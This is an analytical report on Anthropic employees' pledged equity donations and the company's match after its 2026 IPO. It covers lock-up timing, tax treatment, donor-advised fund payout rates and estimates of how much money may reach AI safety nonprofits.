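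The match dilutes everyone's shares, including those of employees who don't take part. Employees who do take part bear almost none of the cost of their own match. The 60,000 shares that Anthropic adds to Hannah's gift reduce the value of the 20,000 she keeps by about $6. The whole program reduces it by about $53,000, but she would lose nearly all of that even if she gave nothing. Each employee can therefore direct millions of dollars to charity at other people's expense, which is a good reason for a company to set limits.

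Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the financial figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before the IPO included a non-cash charity expense of more than $660 million for October 2025 to March 2026. The expense lowers the company's reported profit but uses no cash. Anthropic pays the match in stock, so it does not directly reduce the cash available for salaries or computer chips.

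The $53 billion estimate is about 80 times the $660 million expense. The expense covers only six months, when the shares were worth far less, while the estimate covers every share in the reserve at the price on the first day of trading. Most of the cost has probably yet to appear in the company's accounts. Reported profits could be lower as employees complete their gifts, especially if the share price rises.

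Whether this is unfair to shareholders depends on when they bought. People who bought at $83 could first read about the reserve in the S-1, and the offering price should already have reflected it. Most of the cost probably fell on earlier investors and staff, who already owned shares. Many of those investors invested after Anthropic had begun advertising the match to job applicants, so it should not have surprised them, although few people in 2022 would have guessed that it could cost $50 billion.

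Anthropic's legal form weakens any shareholder objection that employees are choosing charities with other people's money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A gift to an AI safety charity fits that purpose more easily than one to an animal shelter, which is better defended on the grounds that the match helps Anthropic hire and keep good staff.

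### What other AI companies offer

No other leading AI company is publicly known to match equity gifts on this scale. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA offer cash matches to far more people, but the sums are much smaller. Google's match, at $10,000 a year, would take more than 500 years to equal the $5.3 million that Anthropic adds to Hannah's gift, and almost 90 years to equal the $876,000 that Anthropic adds to Victor's.

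If Google's cash match covers Google DeepMind's staff, a researcher there who gives $1 million of Alphabet stock in one year would get about $10,000 added. Hannah would get $3 million added to the same gift, but Victor would get only $876,000 because the gift would exceed his limit.

OpenAI's main charitable vehicle is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of the company and whose board decides how to spend most of OpenAI's charitable money. Faisal reports that Anthropic considers its own Public Benefit Fund roughly analogous to that foundation. But Anthropic's match also spreads tens of billions of dollars across about 2,600 employees, each of whom can back a different charity. A small AI safety group that the OpenAI Foundation turns down has few other sources of OpenAI money on that scale, while a group seeking Anthropic money needs to convince only one early employee.

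## When AI company employees can sell or give their shares

At a private AI company, the employer decides when staff can sell or give away shares. OpenAI's staff waited about 18 months for a donation round the company had promised. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, but a lock-up still covers most of its employees' shares, so the largest gifts will probably not start before spring 2027.

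### Why private shares are hard to give away

Private companies usually reserve the right to approve any transfer of their stock, including a gift, so that they can keep competitors out and control how many shareholders they have. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, handles a trade only if the company explicitly approves it. Before the IPO, Forge told customers that Anthropic had cautioned against unapproved sales and transfers.

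Some investors try to get around these rules with special purpose vehicles, companies that pool outsiders' money to buy a stake. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't allow such vehicles to buy its stock, though many claimed to have access. Some never own any shares and instead sign agreements with an approved shareholder that the company can hardly detect.

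An employee could in theory make a similar deal with a charity by keeping the shares and promising to donate the money from a future sale. But the charity would have only one person's promise, and the employee could not take a tax deduction until the charity received the money.

Early employees may have a stronger legal position than recent hires because under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a restriction added after someone has acquired shares binds that person only if they accept it. Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce its rules, because lawsuits could have delayed the IPO. A charity still has little reason to test the rules, since it would have trouble selling shares whose ownership was in dispute.

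Even if the company approves the gift, the charity needs a buyer for the shares, because it can't pay a researcher's salary in private stock. The large charities that run donor-advised funds have staff who handle such gifts, but they usually want a sale to be likely, such as through a tender offer or an IPO. A five-person AI safety group has no such staff. The donor also needs a credible price, and US tax rules generally require an independent appraisal for a donor to deduct more than $10,000 for a gift of private shares. Most gifts of private AI stock therefore depend on the company arranging a time when employees can give shares and the charity can expect to sell them.

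### OpenAI's delayed donation round

OpenAI ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity*, the company later told staff that another round would follow a share sale to SoftBank. The next round opened in November 2025, about 18 months after that promise.

OpenAI paused equity donations while it changed its corporate structure, which involved negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This reasonably explains some of the delay, because a charity would not want to accept equity whose legal form was about to change. But OpenAI had promoted the chance to donate equity when it competed for staff. Some employees had received six-figure equity grants in 2019 that were worth millions by 2025, and they had no approved way to donate any of that equity.

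OpenAI did let staff sell in the meantime. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Currency, citing a Wall Street Journal story. About 75 of them sold the $30 million maximum the company allowed, for a total of about $2.25 billion, or a third of the sale. The other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each.

OpenAI announced the donation round a month later in a memo to current and former staff. The window was much shorter than the 20 business days a tender offer must stay open. OpenAI strongly recommended that donors see a tax or financial adviser first, which some found hard to do in time. Others had fewer units left to give (OpenAI's staff equity came in units rather than ordinary shares), partly because of the long pause and uncertainty about the company's plans.

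The sellers who had reached the $30 million limit had plenty of cash and could not sell more shares in that round, so giving away some of the rest cost them little in the short term. The Currency reports that some of them put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds. It is unclear how much they gave or how much of it was for AI safety.

A company that controls when staff can donate shares also has some power over former employees. HR Grapevine's source recalled earlier fears that people could lose vested equity if they broke a promise not to disparage OpenAI. A former employee who hopes to give $5 million through the next donation round has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never excludes anyone.

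In August 2026 the press reported a further OpenAI buyback of about $7 billion. A buyback is less useful to donors than a donation round, because donors have to sell their shares and pay tax before giving what is left.

A stock-market listing would eventually let OpenAI's staff give without waiting for a company round. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed paperwork to go public (Bonifacic, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS (*OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). By 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, was saying only that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). If OpenAI listed in September 2027 with a standard 180-day lock-up, most staff could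 not give their shares freely until March 2028.

### What Anthropic's staff could sell before the IPO

Anthropic bought back some employee shares in 2025. In February 2026 it opened a tender offer of up to $6 billion, and staff sold less stock than the buyers wanted. Eligible employees who wanted cash to donate could probably have raised it then.

Many employees who kept their shares presumably expected the price to rise, and it did. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to Forge, and the IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Staff who planned to donate had another reason to keep their shares, because Anthropic matches gifts of shares but not gifts of cash from selling them.

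A donor who thinks the next two years matter most for AI safety has a weaker case for waiting. Suppose an employee could have given a nonprofit $100,000 in February 2026 and instead gives $300,000 in June 2027. The nonprofit gets three times as much, but it can't use the money to hire anyone in 2026. Whether waiting is better depends on how urgent the work is and whether another donor will fund it in the meantime.

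Anthropic also planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO itself. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported this in August 2026 and added that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Anthropic's October S-1 provided for sales by existing holders.

### The lock-up calendar

Anthropic's lock-up periods run from the date of the final prospectus, 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. A conventional lock-up lasts 180 days and covers nearly all existing holders, who can't sell in that time without the underwriters' written consent. The law firm Cooley gives model wording for one in *Shares eligible for future sale*.

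Anthropic's lockup lasts up to 180 days for most holders and releases their shares in stages. The table combines the dates in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with the later dates in Lee's *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (2026).

| Date | Shares that may become free to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, for staff and other non-founder insiders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
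| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| 17 May 2027, or two days after first-quarter results if that is sooner | 3 billion |
| Further dates until November 2027 | The rest |

The fifth release is almost certainly on 2 February, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) puts it 76 days after the prospectus. A guide that Lee found gives 26 February instead.

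The first release was for directors and officers other than the co-founders, and for current and former employees and consultants. Anthropic capped it at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, or 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. This implies that the group held about 3.15 billion locked-up shares, which is close to the 2.8 billion covered by employees' options and stock units.

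So some staff could already have given a meaningful amount. If the cap worked out evenly, Hannah, the early employee with 40,000 shares, could have released 4,000 of them on the first day, worth about $330,000 at $83 each. That would pay for a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit for a year or more, before any match. It is unclear how many people used the release or whether they gave anything. MarketWatch reports that 857 million shares changed hands on the first day, but IPO buyers could have sold most of those. Employees may also have needed the cash for tax.

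The releases between December and the 2026 results cover both investors' and employees' shares, and the totals don't show how many belong to staff. AsiaOne reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, which suggests that the May date matters most to them. Some lock-ups allow earlier gifts, but the charity must agree not to sell the shares until the same date.

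The early-release condition probably won't make much difference. Companies usually publish first-quarter results in late April or early May, so Anthropic's staff might be released from the lock-up two or three weeks before 17 May. Lock-ups often end just after results because outside investors then have the same recent figures as employees.

The seven co-founders have a longer lock-up, which lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus, until 18 November 2027, and can end earlier after the third-quarter results for 2027. Canelakes reports that some of their shares can be released after about 180 days. Employees could therefore make large gifts months before most of the co-founders' money is available.

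Employees can sell or give shares only once the shares have vested and the lock-up has released them. Suppose Victor joined in May 2025 and his shares vest over four years. At the main lock-up release in May 2027, half of his 40,000 shares will have vested, so he can give the 10,000 that Anthropic will match. A colleague who joined in November 2026 will have nothing to give that May because none of their shares will have vested.

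### Giving shares or selling them first

Once employees are free to sell or give their shares, giving the shares is usually much better than selling them and giving the cash. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide for the company's staff from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, says that the type of asset they give matters as much as the amount.

An employee in California might hold $100,000 of shares that she bought for almost nothing by exercising options more than a year ago. If she sells them and pays the top rate of each tax, she owes 20% in federal tax on long-term gains, another 3.8% in federal tax on investment income, and 13.3% to California, which taxes gains like wages. The total is 37.1%, which leaves $62,900 to donate. If she gives the shares directly to a charity, she owes no tax on the gain and neither does the charity when it sells them, so the charity gets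 the full $100,000, less any fees.

An employee who sells shares owes tax of *t*(*V* − *C*), where *t* is the combined tax rate, *V* is the value of the shares and *C* is their cost for tax purposes. The advantage of giving the shares instead shrinks as *C* rises.

| Cost of the shares for tax purposes | Tax if she sells first | Charity gets after a sale | Charity gets from a direct gift |
|---|---|---|---|
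| Almost nothing | $37,100 | $62,900 | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | $18,550 | $81,450 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The situation in the last row is common among newer staff. When a restricted stock unit becomes a share, the employee pays income tax on its value that day, and later gains are measured from that value. Someone whose units became shares at $83 has almost no taxable gain to avoid by donating the shares if the price is still near $83. If the price has fallen below that, the employee is better off selling the shares, claiming the loss and giving the cash, unless a match makes up the difference.

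An employee who exercises ordinary, "nonqualified" options in order to give away the shares owes income tax on the difference between the market price and the fixed price she pays for them. Donating the shares doesn't cancel that tax, though the deduction offsets some of it. The full 37% saving goes mainly to early employees who exercised their options long ago.

The deduction adds to the advantage of a direct gift. Top-bracket donors can save up to 35 cents of federal tax per dollar they deduct under the rules for 2026. If the employee in the first row gives her shares, she deducts $100,000 and saves about $35,000. If she sells and gives the remaining $62,900, she saves about $22,000. Compared with selling and keeping the money, the direct gift costs her $27,900 and the cash gift costs her $40,900. The charity gets $37,100 more from the direct gift, and she is also $13,000 better off. (These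 figures leave out California's deduction and a small part of each year's giving that federal law no longer lets people deduct.)

A very large gift can exceed what the donor can deduct. Federal law limits the deduction for gifts of appreciated shares to 30% of the donor's income each year, and the donor can carry the excess forward for five years. Suppose Hannah has an income of $600,000 a year and gives away $1.75 million of shares. She can deduct $180,000 a year for six years, or $1.08 million in total, and she loses the remaining $670,000 of deductions unless her income rises. She could avoid some of this loss by spreading her gifts over several years, or by giving in a year when she also sells a lot of stock.

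If an employee commits to sell shares in a tender offer and then gives them to a charity, the tax authority can treat her as having sold the shares and donated the cash. To avoid this, she needs to complete the gift before the sale is practically certain.

OpenAI's delays show how much this can cost. Its staff sold units for about $430 each in October 2025, and HR Grapevine puts their fair market value at around $483 when the donation round opened a month later. On the assumptions of the first row, an employee who sold 1,000 units in order to donate would have had about $270,000 left after tax. Had she waited until November, she could have donated the units, worth about $483,000. But she had been waiting since 2024 and could reasonably have stopped believing that the round would happen.

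### How long money stays in donor-advised funds

A private foundation in the United States generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. Donor-advised funds have no such minimum, so an employee could move $7 million into one in May 2027 and recommend no grants for a decade.

Most of the money moves faster than that. The National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that runs such funds and compiles figures on the whole sector, has for years reported annual grants of more than 20% of assets. If Hannah's account received $7 million and paid out 20% of the balance each year, with no investment growth, charities would have about $3.4 million, just under half the money, after three years.

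That average is a poor guide to any one donor's behavior, because it comes from a sector-wide total that combines people who empty their accounts every December with people who leave them alone for years. It is also based mostly on people who did not work in AI.

Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, expects AI staff to give sooner than earlier donors did. "The people working in AI see the impact AI is having already," he told the Associated Press in a story carried by AsiaOne. "And they are giving now, right?" Nash gave no figures, and his company sells donor-advised funds to these employees. He spoke days after the IPO, when most of their shares were still under the lock-up, so any giving he had seen came from salaries, earlier sales or the small portion of stock that was not locked up.

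The argument is still plausible, because an engineer who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 has little reason to save charitable money for 2045. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the same reporter that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" that should make donors act more urgently than earlier generations did. But he also said that few tech executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy and matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending charitable money well is hard.

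Daffy could help settle the question by publishing how long AI company employees' money stays in its accounts compared with other customers' money. The first useful figures would come in 2028, a year after the main lock-up release.

Employees can give quickly without waiting for that evidence. Hannah can choose her recipients during the lock-up and tell them roughly what to expect. If she transfers her shares in the third week of May 2027 and recommends the grants as soon as the fund sells the shares, an AI safety nonprofit could have the money in June.

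## How much money is pledged and how much may reach AI safety

Anthropic's employees had pledged shares worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 23 November 2026, and the company's match would add about $49 billion. If 30% of that $70 billion goes to AI safety and donors pay out 10% a year, AI safety nonprofits will get about $2.1 billion a year. Philanthropists will give the whole field roughly $1.6 billion in 2026, so its funding would more than double. But nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, or how fast, and other plausible inputs give estimates from under $200 million to $10 billion a year.

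### Three pools of Anthropic stock

News reports on Anthropic's charitable windfall differ by more than $100 billion because they count different pools of stock. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion, at about $95 a share, includes employees' pledges, the match and the company's Public Benefit Fund. It leaves out the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Together, all of these were worth about $263 billion at the 23 November close.

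| Pool | At $83 a share | At $87.64 a share | Who chooses the recipients | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' share pledges | $20 billion | $21 billion | Each employee | Final only once the employee transfers the shares |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | $49 billion | The same employees | Depends on the employee's gift |
| Co-founders' promise | $112 billion | $118 billion | Each co-founder | Voluntary and revocable |
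| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | Anthropic | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund |

Only the pledges and the match are employee giving, and employees themselves supply less than a third of that money. Very little of it has reached a charitable account. Employees' donor-advised funds reportedly sold about $250 million of stock in the February 2026 tender offer, less than half a percent of $70 billion.

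The seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), which valued their pledge at the last private price, about $59 a share. At the IPO price, the same pledge was worth $33 billion more.

Anthropic's S-1 calls the co-founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The co-founders could fulfill the pledges by moving shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds, where the money might sit for years. Founders of other companies often hold on to stock to keep control, but Anthropic's co-founders would lose little power by giving. As Sataua explains, a co-founder keeps a say over the controlling vote while holding just 2% of the Class A shares they had at the IPO.

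Most of the co-founders' money may not go to AI safety. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay in which he warned about extreme concentration of wealth, which suggests an interest in inequality as well as AI risk. The Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings program for children, according to AsiaOne.

The Public Benefit Fund is even less likely to become a large AI safety funder. Canelakes reports that Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares to it, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. According to TechCrunch, that baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

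Anthropic chose not to make the fund a charity so that it can switch between different forms of giving. Its main example of how the money could be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It says it keeps its AI safety research inside the main company because that work also has commercial value, which leaves the fund free for other things. Anthropic rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but does not rule out grants for AI safety. It has published no timetable for spending, so nonprofits can't yet count on money from the fund in their budgets.

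Anthropic also gives cash directly, separately from its employees' donations. Its commitments include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for Bay Area charities.

Some early investors may give more to AI safety than most employees do. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety grantmaker. They moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to a spokesperson cited by AsiaOne. The stake could fund a lot of AI safety work, but it came from an investment rather than anyone's pay.

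### What a 2025 estimate got wrong

In early 2025, when investors were discussing a $60 billion valuation for Anthropic, one estimate of its staff's future donations went like this:

$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year

Founders and employees own 30% of the company, and half of that has vested. A fifth of them donate, and each gives a fifth of their equity over four years. A one-for-one match would raise the total to $180 million a year, and a three-for-one match to $360 million.

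Some people thought even this estimate was too optimistic, because they doubted that a fifth of the staff would give away a fifth of their equity so soon. The person who made the estimate offered an even-odds bet that donations of Anthropic equity would pass $400 million within four years, not counting the match. Employees have now pledged so much that $400 million is about 2% of the total.

| Input | Early 2025 | November 2026 |
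|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $60 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Part that founders and employees own | 30% | About 26%, or 16% without the co-founders |
| Part of that which has vested | 50% | Unknown |
| People who donate | 20% | About 50% of staff take part in the match |
| Equity each donor gives | 20% | About 17% pledged, on a rough calculation |
| Years over which they give | 4 | Mostly from spring 2027 |

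The valuation was the input that went most wrong. With the new figures for employees alone, and still assuming that half of their equity has vested, the formula gives:

$1.5 trillion × 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.17 ÷ 4 ≈ $2.6 billion a year

That is 28 times the original estimate, mostly because the valuation rose 25-fold. Participation was also much higher than assumed, but excluding the co-founders roughly cancels that increase. The co-founders don't belong in the formula because they can't use the match and have promised 80% of their equity, not 20%.

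TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, which would turn $2.6 billion from employees into about $8.5 billion a year. This estimate covers money going into charity accounts, not grants to working nonprofits.

### How forecasters get to $37 billion a year

The best-known forecast covers several groups of donors and all charitable causes. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Ransohoff expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of those assets each year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

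Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the figure might be "$40-ish billion" if donors spend that fast. Berger uses Ransohoff's spending rate and a similar figure for assets, so the two estimates aren't independent. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Berger put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and warned that both inputs were highly uncertain. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's IPO and the Public Benefit Fund.

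Berger links roughly half of the $400 billion to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board decides how to spend it. Most of the other half belongs to people connected with Anthropic, including the co-founders. Employees' pledges and the match come to $70 billion, which at 10% a year is $7 billion. Employee giving to all causes would therefore be less than a fifth of the $40 billion a year.

Reich thought 10% a year could be far too high, because wealthy Americans have tended to give only 1% or 1.5%. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, makes the same objection in Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* and puts the usual rate for the ultra-wealthy at about 1.2% of assets. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year.

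But that comparison isn't quite fair to Ransohoff. The 1.2% figure measures giving against everything rich people own, most of which they never promised to charity. Ransohoff's 10% applies to money that donors have already set aside for giving. The usual rates for money in charitable accounts are much higher:

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Yearly giving from $370 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Giving by the ultra-wealthy, as a share of all their assets | $4.4 billion |
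| 5% | Legal minimum for private foundations | $18.5 billion |
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion |
| 25% | Approximate payout from donor-advised funds | $92.5 billion |

The 25% figure comes from *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026). It overstates what charities receive, because a substantial part of those payouts goes from one donor-advised fund to another. Allardice and Goldberg lead organizations that would benefit if donors gave faster, but their point about transfers is still a good reason not to use the full 25%.

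10% a year seems reasonable, perhaps even cautious, for shares already in a donor-advised fund. It is less cautious for pledged shares, some of which may never be donated.

### How much might go to AI safety

A guess from March 2026, by someone who advises donors, was that about 30% of Anthropic donations would go to causes concerned with the long-term future. Its author called the numbers wild guesses. Applied to the employee pool, it gives:

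$70 billion × 30% × 10% = $2.1 billion a year

Long-term causes also include work such as preventing engineered pandemics, so AI safety would get somewhat less than this. If it got four-fifths of the money, it would receive about $1.7 billion. The table below starts from the full 30%.

| Assumptions | AI safety funding per year |
|---|---|
| $70 billion, 30% to AI safety, 10% payout | $2.1 billion |
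| Half of the $70 billion never arrives | $1.05 billion |
| Only 10% goes to AI safety | $700 million |
| 50% goes to AI safety | $3.5 billion |
| Donors pay out 5% a year | $1.05 billion |
| Donors pay out 20% a year | $4.2 billion |
| $35 billion, 10% to AI safety, 5% payout | $175 million |
| $100 billion, 50% to AI safety, 20% payout | $10 billion |

The pool could reach $100 billion if employees pledged more shares or the share price rose by about 40%. The highest estimate is 57 times the lowest, even though no single input varies by more than a factor of five.

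The $1.6 billion estimate for the field's 2026 funding is also uncertain. It assumes about $1.2 billion for AI safety from Coefficient and about $400 million from other philanthropists. According to Smith, Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion. If that commitment covers a single year, Coefficient won't have enough left to give $1.2 billion to AI safety. If it gave $800 million instead, the field's total would be $1.2 billion, and $2.1 billion of Anthropic money would exceed it by even more.

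AI safety groups would receive less than $2.1 billion in 2027. If half of the pledged shares reach donor-advised funds by the middle of that year and the accounts then pay out 10% a year, the groups would get about $500 million by December. If the investments don't grow, a 10% payout would also shrink the balance each year, and grants would fall from $2.1 billion in the first full year to about $1.4 billion in the fifth.

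The 30% is the hardest input to check, because nobody has published a survey of where Anthropic's employees plan to give. In the 2020 EA Survey, about 13.5% of the donations that Rethink Priorities could assign to a main cause went to long-term and AI charities. Most of those donors didn't work in AI, and AI has become much more urgent since 2019, so Anthropic's early staff will probably give a larger share. Newer staff may have no connection with effective altruism and may prefer to give to their old university or a local food bank. Another guess, from later in 2026, implies that AI safety work its author considers good would receive about a fifth of the pledged money.

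A few people could also change the average a lot. An early employee with $500 million of equity can give half and direct $1 billion with the match. Twenty such people would control almost 30% of the pool. If most of them cared mainly about AI safety, the 30% guess could be right even if few of their 2,600 colleagues in the program gave anything to the field.

### Other causes that want the money

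Global health charities are probably AI safety's strongest competitors for this money. A malaria charity can tell a donor roughly how many nets $1 million will buy and how many deaths they will prevent, and no AI safety group can make a similar estimate. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work influenced many effective altruists, told the Associated Press that AI wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, already suggests in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* that donors fund bed nets and treatment for severely malnourished children, among other things. It expects AI philanthropy of $50 billion to $100 billion a year, well above Ransohoff's minimum.

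Employees who let an adviser choose where their money goes may fund causes other than AI safety without having planned to. Transformer notes that GiveWell and Coefficient distribute money among charities based on their own research, and that much of it goes to work unrelated to AI. Coefficient told Transformer in early 2026 that over the previous few years it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing.

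The Information reports that organizations working on neglected causes, such as the welfare of shrimp, are also talking to AI employees who may soon be able to donate. These causes appeal to effective altruists because few other donors fund them, which is much the same reason AI safety once did. AI safety now gets more than $1 billion a year, so many AI company employees could find the case for donating to it weaker.

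The field may also struggle to use the money. Thirty percent of $70 billion is $21 billion, or about 13 years of AI safety funding at the 2026 level. AI safety groups can't hire ten times as many researchers in a year without lowering their standards. An employee who cares about both AI and malaria could reasonably fund AI safety groups until those groups can't find more good people to hire, and give the rest to charities that buy bed nets.

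However, Reich argued in Asterisk that people who expect AI to create material abundance within 10 or 20 years should give much more now, because fewer causes may need their money later. Employees who also expect AI to be dangerous have a stronger reason to fund safety work before then. Such donors would raise both the 30% and the 10% in the estimate.

### Whether donors keep their promises

Most earlier technology fortunes reached charities slowly. Bill Gates and Bill Hewlett created very large foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took up public philanthropy. Transformer found that technology billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies went public, and often not until they retired. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years. They are busy, and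 choosing where to give takes time.

Callahan thinks the Facebook co-founders changed this pattern. Mark Zuckerberg and Dustin Moskovitz each set up a way to give with his wife while still building companies. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the most relevant precedent for Anthropic's donors because they were young, took advice from effective altruists and funded AI safety before it was popular.

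Even so, giving away their fortune is taking them a long time. They started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, most of it theirs, yet a comparison in Transformer implies that Moskovitz still had about $10 billion in early 2026. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy, that the couple were only now approaching a "spend-down rate", at which they would give money away faster than their fortune grows. It is optimistic to expect thousands of busy engineers to reach that rate in five years when two of the most committed donors in technology took about 15 to approach it.

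Since 2010, some of the world's richest people have signed the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to give away most of their wealth. The pledge is not legally binding, and Allardice and Goldberg call the follow-through underwhelming. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor Peter Thiel has encouraged around a dozen signers, including Elon Musk, to withdraw. The Anthropic co-founders can also revoke their promise, as can people who have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a tenth of their income, including Dario Amodei and many effective altruists.

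Employees will probably keep their share pledges more often than Giving Pledge signers keep theirs, mainly because charities also lose the company's match when an employee backs out, whereas no one else's money depends on a Giving Pledge signer following through.

Callahan expects Anthropic's people to follow through eventually: "Because what else are you going to do with all the money?" That is a good argument about a co-founder with $20 billion, who could give away 80% and still have $4 billion, but a weaker one about a newer employee with $2 million in shares who has pledged $500,000. After tax, the $500,000 could be most of a deposit on a house in San Francisco, and the pledge is matched only one for one. But large holders have pledged most of the money, so many smaller donors could change their minds without reducing the total much.

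## How Bay Area networks and advisers shape the choice of recipients

Anthropic engineers with millions of dollars to give away usually have demanding jobs and no experience making grants. Most will probably rely on people they already know and on a few advisers who know the same people. One adviser, Coefficient Giving, expects to account for more than half of what large AI safety funders give in 2026. These donors and advisers can find good groups and fund them quickly. But a project they overlook or dislike has few other sources of funding, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

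### Where the donors live and whom they know

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, while Google DeepMind, the main exception, is based in London. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings to shift the center of philanthropy to Silicon Valley. There is no public breakdown of Anthropic's 5,300 employees by city, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $70 billion in pledges and matching shares belongs to people in the Bay Area. Most of it probably does, because early employees hold most of the stock and joined when the company had few other offices.

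Effective altruists as a whole are much more spread out. *EA Survey 2024* (Elsey and Moss) found that 6.7% of respondents lived in London and 5.7% in the Bay Area, and that most lived outside the big hubs. It surveyed the whole movement, though, and there seems to be no survey of where AI safety donors live. In an older edition, 63% of Bay Area respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere, so the Bay Area's share of AI safety donors is probably above 5.7%. Its share of the money must be far higher, because so much of that money is Anthropic stock.

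Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the San Francisco effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice the combined total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Those four together employ far more people than Anthropic. Recruiting and travel may explain some of the gap. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, who may have come to hire, and many DeepMind staff would have had to fly from London.

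Staff who didn't register are harder to classify. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) sorts the newly rich staff who worry him into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious. The last group could include almost anyone at the company.

Ties among senior people are easier to document. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dario Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes making the same move after leading a research team at Open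 Philanthropy.

The training program MATS also connects the two organizations. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls giving the program that became MATS its first $250,000 in 2019, and discloses that his wife now works there. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some of them at the largest AI companies. An engineer could therefore train at a program that Coefficient funds, become wealthy at Anthropic, and then ask Coefficient where to donate.

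### How an engineer might choose

Suppose Hannah, the early Anthropic employee with about $7 million to direct, wants to choose recipients before the main lock-up release in May 2027. No survey covers how people in her position decide, but the services available to them suggest a likely route.

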